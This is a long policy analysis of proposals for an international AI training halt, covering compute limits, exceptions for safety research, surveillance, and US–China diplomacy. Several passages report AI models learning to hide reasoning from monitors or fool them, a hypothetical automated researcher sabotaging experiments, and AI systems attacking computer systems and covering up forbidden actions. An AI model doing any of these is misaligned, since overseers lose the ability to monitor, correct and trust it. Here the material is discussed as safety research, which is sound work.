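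Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. MIRI considers a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Kokotajlo accepts the larger risk because he thinks every alternative is worse, so they disagree mostly about how dangerous a long halt would be.

### Research as the default or the exception

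In the online discussion of the MIRI draft, a supporter of Plan A complained that the draft would slow safety research considerably and lacked a good plan for ending the halt. A supporter of a shutdown answered that the international body could relax the rules once developers had credible evidence that their systems were safe.

The Plan A supporter asked whether the world would then be "basically just back in the plan A regime". The shutdown supporter did not see this as a problem, since MIRI also wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually. In this person's view, the plans differ mainly in what governments should aim for in the near term, after stopping the race.

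As the commenter who imagined the DARPA petition pointed out, Plan A is meant to make large safety experiments possible, while the MIRI draft treats them as exceptions and gives priority to controlling the whole field. The commenter also doubted that more capable models would bring the rapid progress that Plan A's supporters hope for.

An international body that approved a few dozen experiments a year would still differ considerably from Plan A. It would not have to publish the research, and no country would need to put its data centres within reach of a rival. Most companies would have stopped developing frontier models, so an official who refused a request would simply leave the halt in place, whereas a refusal under Plan A would interrupt a large and profitable industry. If the body also approved commercial models and raised everyone's limits, the Plan A supporter would be right that little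 difference remained.

The starting point also affects which changes governments can make later. The shutdown supporter thought that a world which had fully carried out Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a shutdown. The Plan A supporter was not sure that a shutdown would be politically harder, since it might appeal more to people who dislike technology. But by the mid-2030s in the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work and most people live on payments that AI makes possible, so voters might refuse a shutdown in 2036 even if they would have accepted one in 2029.

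### Plan S and Plan A*

The day after publishing the plan, the authors wrote in AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that they still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. Their scenario includes a shutdown as an alternative called Plan S, which one of them told a reader "might even be better than Plan A".

Plan S would ban AI research that uses a lot of compute. Governments could enforce the ban with declarations and physical inspections, without access to one another's code. Plan A compares Plan S to MIRI's proposal, and Plan A's own six-month stop in 2029 works the same way. Plan A's main objection to Plan S is that a shutdown would probably break down eventually, leaving the world in the same race as before. This objection would be much weaker if countries also dismantled the chip industry, and one of Plan A's authors called that version of Plan S "plausibly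 as good or better" than Plan A.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, described a compromise called "Plan A*". Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let training methods keep improving, though more slowly because chips would be scarce. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Someone replying in the same discussion ranked it among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

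Forethought leans towards a similar approach, in which countries stop building AI chips and factories at first and let models improve slowly through better software. A collapse would be less sudden. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because adding chips later is simpler than persuading owners to destroy them. However, better methods leak to secret projects, and the most efficient ones may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer.

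Plan A* would bring back some of the problems a halt creates for safety researchers. Large experiments might be legal, but researchers would compete with companies for a limited supply of chips, and companies could usually pay more. Governments that wanted the experiments done would have to reserve compute for them, and somebody would again have to decide which teams deserved it.

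## The case against giving an international body this power

Whoever hands out scarce or forbidden compute has power over everyone who wants it. Some critics would keep that power with national governments, and others would leave decisions about training to the companies. They object to the monitoring an international body would need and to the advantage such a body could give its leading members. They also doubt that rival governments would use it to make sensible decisions about research.

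### Monitoring chips and the people who use them

Inspectors can't tell permitted computing from forbidden computing without access to the machines. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that under Plan A, optical taps in data centres would let governments read almost everything people asked AI systems to do. Plan A includes "zero data retention", under which a company keeps no record of a customer's questions, but this guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Up to 100 million more would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none, so the fully private share could be about a millionth of the total. The critic expects people to run businesses and election campaigns with AI advice, and compares the plan to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

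One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse if only a few companies and governments had frontier AI and the public could not see how they used it. This doesn't fully answer the critic's point that a government caught training AI illegally could lose its data centres, while one that dropped the privacy rules would face no comparable penalty.

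Monitoring under the MIRI draft would probably be less intrusive, because inspectors might be able to distinguish training a model from running one without reading anyone's conversations. But Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first. They concede that a government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and researcher tracking for authoritarian purposes, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They suggest control by several countries, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that governments can run such systems, but governments could still abuse them.

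Monitoring might also have to extend to smaller clusters. If training methods kept getting three times more efficient each year, inspectors would have to cut the minimum cluster size they monitor to a third each year to keep the same level of control. A minimum of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, since 3^2.5 is roughly 16. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. People who oppose the research ban on grounds of liberty therefore have to consider that governments might inspect far more computers without it.

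Research exceptions add little to the surveillance that a halt would require. The chips in an approved project would be under guard anyway, and inspectors would have to look for secret projects even if the body granted no exceptions. The objection to surveillance therefore applies to almost any enforceable halt, including a strict prohibition, unless governments also destroyed most of the chips.

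### Who would hold the strongest models

During a halt, an exception could be the only lawful way to train a model stronger than everyone else's. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would control who got an exception. A team from India could apply, but India could not stop an American or Chinese project that it considered dangerous.

A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks this problem is almost unavoidable. The commenter argues that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a nearly identical version that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that the governments and companies in charge would always benefit more from that version. For example, they could adopt Plan A without its privacy rules. The commenter accepts that a very alert public might prevent this but is extremely pessimistic that it would, and thinks only a full shutdown could avoid concentrating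 power. This supports a strict prohibition, because officials can't keep a powerful new model for themselves if nobody is allowed to train one.

The danger depends on which exceptions the body grants. The Brazilian team's model, for example, would give nobody a lead. The body could refuse every request likely to produce a model stronger than those already in public use, but it would then have to turn away safety researchers who wanted to study stronger models, including some with good reasons.

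Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, control over the most powerful technology would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", with little public oversight and few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. A halt, in their view, would give governments time to create better institutions first. They offer no calculation for the figure, but the leadership of one company is a smaller group than two governments and an international staff. The comparison is less persuasive against critics who want strong national regulation, since those critics don't defend the present course.

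### Vetoes, trades and delays

Governments could veto good research. They could break the deadlock by agreeing to approve each other's projects, but this might not improve the decisions. A government gains from such a trade whenever its own project benefits it more than its rival's project harms it, and neither government has to consider the danger to anyone else.

Even a body that wanted to help researchers might be slow to approve their experiments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. A halt would make delays less harmful, because companies would no longer be racing ahead while researchers waited, but the agreement might not last. With the 5 per cent yearly risk of collapse assumed earlier, a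 team waiting four months for approval would face about a 1.7 per cent chance that the halt ended first. If the team ran ten experiments and designed each one after seeing the previous result, it would spend 40 months waiting, with a 16 per cent chance of collapse during that time. Approving a whole series at once would avoid most of this delay, though reviewers would have to judge experiments that the team had not yet designed.

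### The Atomic Development Authority

Governments negotiated over an even more powerful body in 1946. That March, advisers to the US State Department led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan for an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made material for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do work that the planners considered safe, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors under licence.

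The planners wanted the Authority to do weapons research, even though its purpose was disarmament, so that it would know more than any country that tried to cheat and would recognise when a discovery had made a safe activity dangerous. They also doubted that an agency that only policed others would attract good scientists. An AI body on this model would run the dangerous experiments in its own laboratory, as MAGIC would, instead of granting exceptions to outside teams.

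The planners were partly wrong about which work was safe. They thought countries could run power stations on "denatured" plutonium, which was supposed to be unsuitable for bombs. Later work showed that plutonium from power reactors can be used in a bomb. Officials who classified AI experiments could likewise approve a dangerous one because of a mistaken technical belief.

The talks failed, so the Authority was never tested. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered with a different one five days later. Baruch wanted a working system of controls before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States was still the only country with atomic weapons. Gromyko wanted countries to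 ban the weapons immediately and destroy their stocks within three months. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check for such a program.

Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which usually lost votes at the United Nations in those years, regarded its veto as essential protection. It also objected that free access for inspectors and international ownership of its mines would interfere in its internal affairs. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

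The MIRI draft makes the opposite choice on the veto, so China would not have to trust a majority that might favour the United States. This removes one of the Soviet reasons for refusing to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with confidence-building and openness and working up to the full halt. That resembles Baruch's sequence, although the gap between the two sides is much smaller now. The critic of Plan A put the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, whereas in 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

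Inspection might be harder to agree on, because data centres hold commercial and military secrets and a thief can copy a model without removing anything. The 1946 planners wanted other countries to have enough warning to respond if a government seized an atomic plant. The body could provide similar warning by spreading chips widely. At the speed assumed earlier, a government that seized 10,000 H100s would need about three years to match GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute. But if it seized a site that held a finished, powerful model, other countries might have no warning.

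The failure of the 1946 talks is a serious reason for doubt, but it is a single case. The United States went on making bombs during the negotiations, and Stalin had ordered an urgent Soviet programme before they began, so perhaps no plan could have succeeded.

### Regulation by one government

A national regulator doesn't need a rival country's consent. Amodei (2026) makes the most prominent recent proposal for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. He wants companies to slow AI development, but he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

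Amodei's outline for American legislation would require AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training that it considered too risky. Otherwise, a safety team could go ahead with a large run, whereas under a halt it would first have to prove that it needed the compute.

Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. After developing a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes partly to investor pressure and competition. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and says the delay helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues in its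 internal systems.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies gaining control of the rules meant to restrain them, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks had argued in September that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

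Others share the suspicion about the companies' motives. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests the companies may want rules to protect their market position. On the right, Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it originated them. On the left, Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

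The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and resident evaluators would cost a small company a larger share of its budget. A waiting period would mostly hold back whichever company had the strongest model, giving its competitors time to catch up. That also explains why companies ask for a law when they could wait voluntarily. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, far short of the 60 to 90 that its chief executive recommends. An international body could be open to capture too, because independent reviewers would be hard to find.

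The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Congress may want more after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

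The government has also used compulsion. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

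A company that wanted to avoid Anthropic's experience would have no published criteria to follow. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness because it leaves "deemed safe" undefined. A national decision is therefore no less arbitrary, but it is faster, and American companies can challenge their own government in court or lobby Congress. Foreign researchers and customers have much less recourse, although a dangerous American model could harm them too.

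### What governments have agreed so far

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for coordination with China on safety, while keeping the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips.

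China's first public response was cool. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). Beijing might understandably distrust a proposal to slow down together while the United States kept its advantage in chips, and the Soviet Union made a similar complaint in 1946.

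Guo gave a fuller answer the next day, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He said China takes AI's risks seriously, gives equal weight to development and security, and wants governments to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI from getting out of control. Chinese authorities had just published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of risks and recommends technical and regulatory measures. Guo said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance.

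These statements neither accept nor reject a limit on training. They fit awkwardly with the MIRI draft, whose two-member Council would give China far more power than a UN body open to every state, but would leave most countries without a vote. In October China also invited more countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed in 2025, and to cooperate on building their AI capabilities (Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026)). Countries with little AI industry may prefer help with development to an agreement that forbids it. In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, again called for international cooperation on AI governance (EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026)).

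China might also doubt that it needs a deal. The critic of Plan A points out that China leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI threatens its future. One of Plan A's authors replied that the country that is behind usually has more reason to want an agreement, so the United States might become more interested in one if China caught up.

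The United States and China have agreed on something much smaller, a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, which the White House announced after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they will also speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it gives neither government a say in the other's training runs.

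Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. His office says Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Xi's remark about human control suggests that China could accept the general principle. But the British outline doesn't include a training limit or a body to grant exceptions, so governments could sign it without settling who may decide that a particular experiment is too dangerous.

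## Whether safety research needs large training runs and can be kept apart from capability research

Giving anyone the power to grant exceptions makes sense only if important safety research needs training runs that a halt would forbid. Even then, exceptions could do more harm than good if the same runs helped people build stronger AI, or if reviewers often approved runs that the research didn't need.

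### How much compute recent studies needed

A rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the compute a study used. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, and running it takes about 2.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, and much of their work needs little computing power. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool called the Jacobian lens, which shows what concepts a model is using partway through a calculation. The tool estimates how a small change in activity at one layer of the network would affect the output, and averages this over many positions in a text. Some positions add mostly noise, so they sorted the activity into groups, fitted a separate lens to each, and gave little weight to the bad lenses. The new lens revealed intermediate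 steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

Their online demonstration uses a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to store on one H100. The calculations don't change the model's parameters, but they take about as much compute per token as training. For 100 million tokens, that would be about 1.6 x 10^19 FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of what the MIRI draft allows without approval.

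Other ways of reading a model involve training it. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. The draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 17 billion tokens of such training for a model with a trillion parameters, equivalent to the text of more than 100,000 novels.

The draft's limits would not affect tests of finished models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used such tests and found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

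*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes work on three deliberately flawed models. Their written reasoning, or "chain of thought", had become less useful to a reader, for instance because training had taught the model to shorten it or to hide things from a monitor. The team post-trained the models with a reward for reasoning that was informative about the final answer, and monitoring improved in all three cases. The reward did not come from a monitor, which matters because a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to fool it. Post-training a 30-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 1.8 x 10^20 FLOP, well below the approval threshold.

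Changing a model's main training data costs more. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that could teach a model about biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and stayed resistant through 300 million tokens of further training on it. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The compute for one model was roughly:

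6 x 6.9 x 10^9 x 5.5 x 10^11 ≈ 2.3 x 10^22 FLOP

Under the MIRI draft, the team would have needed approval and inspectors but not an exception. It could have used about 44 times as much compute before reaching the training limit.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, is the research that comes closest to needing forbidden runs. It studies how well models solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. The first ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, and some changes to the network's design also increase it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and training on text written by models can both increase the second. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude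 that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Anyone with access to the finished models could repeat such tests during a halt, but training a new series of equally strong models would require an exception.

| Kind of study | Example | Rough compute | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's internals | Ayonrinde and Lindsey | 1.6 x 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens | Allowed without approval |
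| Post-training flawed models | Bakker and Anwar | 1.8 x 10^20 FLOP for a 30-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens | Allowed without approval |
| Changing the main training data | O'Brien and colleagues | 2.3 x 10^22 FLOP per model | Allowed with approval |
| Comparing frontier models of different strength | Wang and colleagues | Small if the models exist, up to about 10^27 FLOP to train the largest again | Tests allowed, new large models forbidden |

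### Whether small experiments are good enough

Researchers would probably like to run larger experiments than these examples. Teams choose experiments that fit the computing power they have, so a study may have been small because the team couldn't get more chips.

Small experiments can also mislead researchers about large models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs and training recipes had reduced it 3.7-fold. But they warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to absorb a lot of bad text. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' result with a 6.9-billion-parameter model cannot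 settle the Brazilian team's worry that filtering may fail in a much larger one.

Researchers can study many large-scale problems without training anything, because companies have already trained models far above the limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of a series of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers existing evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without written reasoning, much as Wang and colleagues found. Gathering it required no new training run, though draganover wants all the leading companies to publish the figures needed to show the relationship properly.

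Researchers can't use existing models to study a problem that only a stronger model would have. This limit would matter less in the first years of a halt, when nobody would lawfully be building the stronger model. It would matter more when governments considered lifting the halt, since they would want to know whether safety methods that worked on old models still worked on a new one. An international body could reasonably refuse large training runs for years and then allow a series of them, each only slightly larger than the last.

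Stronger models can also change what researchers need to know. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company wants to find out why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

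People who favour exceptions can point out that researchers saw how serious hidden reasoning was becoming only because companies kept training better models. But those models were also arriving so quickly that Anthropic's team set aside its slower project of explaining one model completely. The team could return to that project during a halt, and it would need a lot of time but not necessarily any new large runs. A complete explanation has proved difficult even though the team's company has some of the world's strongest models, so a shortage of large models is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

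Before any halt begins, researchers could find out how much safety research depends on scale. They could study several safety methods using only models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, record their predictions of how each method will perform on much larger existing models, and then test those predictions. If the predictions were usually right, few teams would deserve an exception. If they were wrong about particular kinds of question, such as what a model can infer from filtered data, reviewers would know which requests to take seriously.

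### Whether more capable AI should do the research

Some people want stronger models both as research assistants and as objects of study. In the online discussion of the MIRI draft, one commenter argued that safety research needs more than time. Smarter AIs could help with the work, researchers could experiment on them, and more compute, money and talent would help too. The commenter wanted supporters of a halt to compare an extra year of research using today's AIs with an extra year using better ones, and thought people should do safety research on the most capable models they could study at minimal risk.

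The commenter who imagined the DARPA petition replied that researchers could get much more help from AI by using its existing abilities better. The commenter expected any international deal to take at least a year, and more likely three, by which time AI would have reached the limit of what was safe. They didn't believe anyone could build an AI that did research from start to finish, or a fundamentally smarter assistant, without unacceptable danger at scale.

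Existing models have become more useful since then. An OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use, so if states signed it now, safety teams could have extremely capable assistants without needing an exception for safety research.

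Mathematics is an unusually good subject for AI researchers, though, because a computer can check a proof line by line. No program can check an argument that a new model will behave well in untested situations. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. That estimate covers tasks for which people can say exactly what counts as success, which they can't do for much of safety research.

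Capability research can often proceed by trial and error. Patel and Han cite a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, that automated researchers could try different training data and see how the resulting models performed. A stronger automated researcher might therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, unless people controlled what it worked on. If Wang and colleagues are right, better pretraining would also let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. One with the wrong goals could then sabotage an experiment, and its written reasoning might not show it.

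People who want to use such assistants can answer that they don't have to trust any single one. They can have several different AIs check each result, repeat important experiments, and regularly test the AIs on problems whose answers they already know. This should catch careless mistakes, but it would be less effective if all the AIs had learned the same faults from similar training.

More AI labour might also be less useful without more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 x compute^0.45. If AI assistants increased research labour tenfold and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast, since 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5. If compute also increased tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. A team with excellent AI assistants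 might therefore still ask for compute. The formula may fit safety research badly, though, because a shortage of chips would hardly affect a theorist who needs no experiments.

Researchers could test the two views using flawed models like those in the monitorability study. They could plant a different fault in each of 50 models, then ask successive generations of existing AIs to find and repair the faults. If each generation did much better than the one before, training a stronger AI might be worth some risk. If many copies of an older AI did equally well when given more time, a request to train a stronger one would be hard to justify. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so success in this test would be weaker evidence than failure.

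### How safety research makes models more capable

Learning from human feedback was partly a safety project, and it became one of the methods that made AI commercially successful. Its inventors wanted to teach an AI system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People choose the better of two attempts by the system. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the system to do what this model scores highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

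Five years later, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on versions of GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The training had made the small model much better at doing what people asked, without giving it more knowledge than the large one. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

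The reinforcement learning for the largest version took about 5.2 x 10^21 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the compute for GPT-3's original training. The MIRI draft would allow a run of that size without approval, so its training limits would not have stopped the best-known case of safety research making AI more useful. Only its separate restrictions on research could have, and officials would have had to foresee in 2017 that research on teaching a robot to do a backflip would affect chatbots.

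People disagree about whether this work was bad for safety overall. Christiano argued in 2023 that it had done more good than harm, partly because developers would soon have found similar methods without it. This last point is weaker during a halt, when far fewer people would be looking for such methods.

Other safety work can help capability research more directly. A tool that shows why a model lied may also show why it got a calculation wrong. Data filtering is even more closely connected to capability research. Patel and Han describe public datasets whose makers trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents, to predict which text would improve a model's performance. A safety team can train a similar classifier to recognise text about biological weapons, using different examples but much of the same software and skill. In Patel and Han's small models, better data contributed more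 than three times as much to efficiency as better model designs and training recipes did.

Progress on safety tests can also be hard to distinguish from progress in general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on standard ability tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, including those on tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, so a company could get better safety results just by building a more capable model. Results on tests of bias followed capability much less. More capable models were less safe on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more.

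The 2026 findings about hidden reasoning resemble the weapons result. As pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so this aspect of safety tends to get worse. A team that kept monitoring just as reliable while models became stronger would have made progress, even though its score had not changed. A review panel should therefore ask how a method performs among equally capable models. Ren and colleagues' correlations are two years old and come from much weaker models, so the panel couldn't rely on them to decide which tests are useful now.

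To find out whether a particular safety method makes models more capable, researchers could train two models with the same data and compute, use the method on only one of them, and compare their general abilities. A correlation between tests can't establish this. The researchers could then calculate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. Officials could treat a method equivalent to 2 per cent more compute mainly as safety research, but one equivalent to 100 per cent more would also be an important advance in capability, whatever its inventors had intended. Safety teams could start publishing this figure now, using models small enough to need no approval.

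### What a permitted run gives away

A training run produces a model, and engineers also learn something from it about how to train the next one. Guards can protect the model, at least for a while. Anyone who copied the Brazilian team's model would have the result of 5 x 10^25 FLOP of training and could run it on a few servers without owning a large cluster.

This advantage would shrink with time. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train an equally capable model. At that rate, the requirement would fall 50-fold in about three and a half years, and anyone could then train such a model with 10^24 FLOP. This would take nearly ten years if the halt's research ban slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, and less than two if the fall were tenfold a year.

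A better training method could help other projects more than the model itself. Suppose the Brazilian engineers accidentally discovered how to halve the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute normally falls by a factor of three each year, everyone who learned the method, including people in secret projects, would gain about seven and a half months of ordinary progress at once.

Large runs are especially informative because some methods work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports this effect in real experiments on methods from 2012 to 2023, whose benefits grew with the amount of compute.

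During a halt, researchers could therefore try many ideas on small models without knowing which would still work on large models. At the speed assumed earlier, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish a training run of 10^19 FLOP, the largest size Patel and Han used, in about ten minutes. It could do 50,000 such runs in a year, probably without inspectors noticing. The owner could then use one approved run at 10^25 FLOP to find out whether the best idea was worth pursuing at scale. This gives reviewers a good reason to require old methods, as the Brazilian permit does.

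Companies already guard this sort of knowledge. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Pachocki wrote that even publishing OpenAI's loss figures took some thought, since they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

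### How quickly training is getting cheaper

The threefold estimate in the MIRI draft is close to three others listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold in 2025, and Dario Amodei guessed fourfold.

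This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* produced an earlier estimate by using 231 models of different dates and sizes to work out how much less compute later models needed. But developers were using more compute and better methods at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the true figure could be ten times a year or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, officials who restricted only algorithms might miss the main reason that training needs less compute over time.

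METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, November 2026) analysed OpenAI's tests of how well 13 models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. Prediction error, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

The threefold estimate measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same ability, excluding the benefit of larger runs. METR's figure measures how much better OpenAI's newest models predict code, for any reason, including larger runs. Because the two measure different things, the threefold estimate should not be multiplied by seven. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much the loss falls when a developer uses more compute with the same methods.

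An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI's training compute grew fivefold in a year while the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.156. If ten times as much compute reduced it by 0.1 with unchanged methods, the year's fall would be worth about 36 times as much compute:

10^(0.156 / 0.1) ≈ 36

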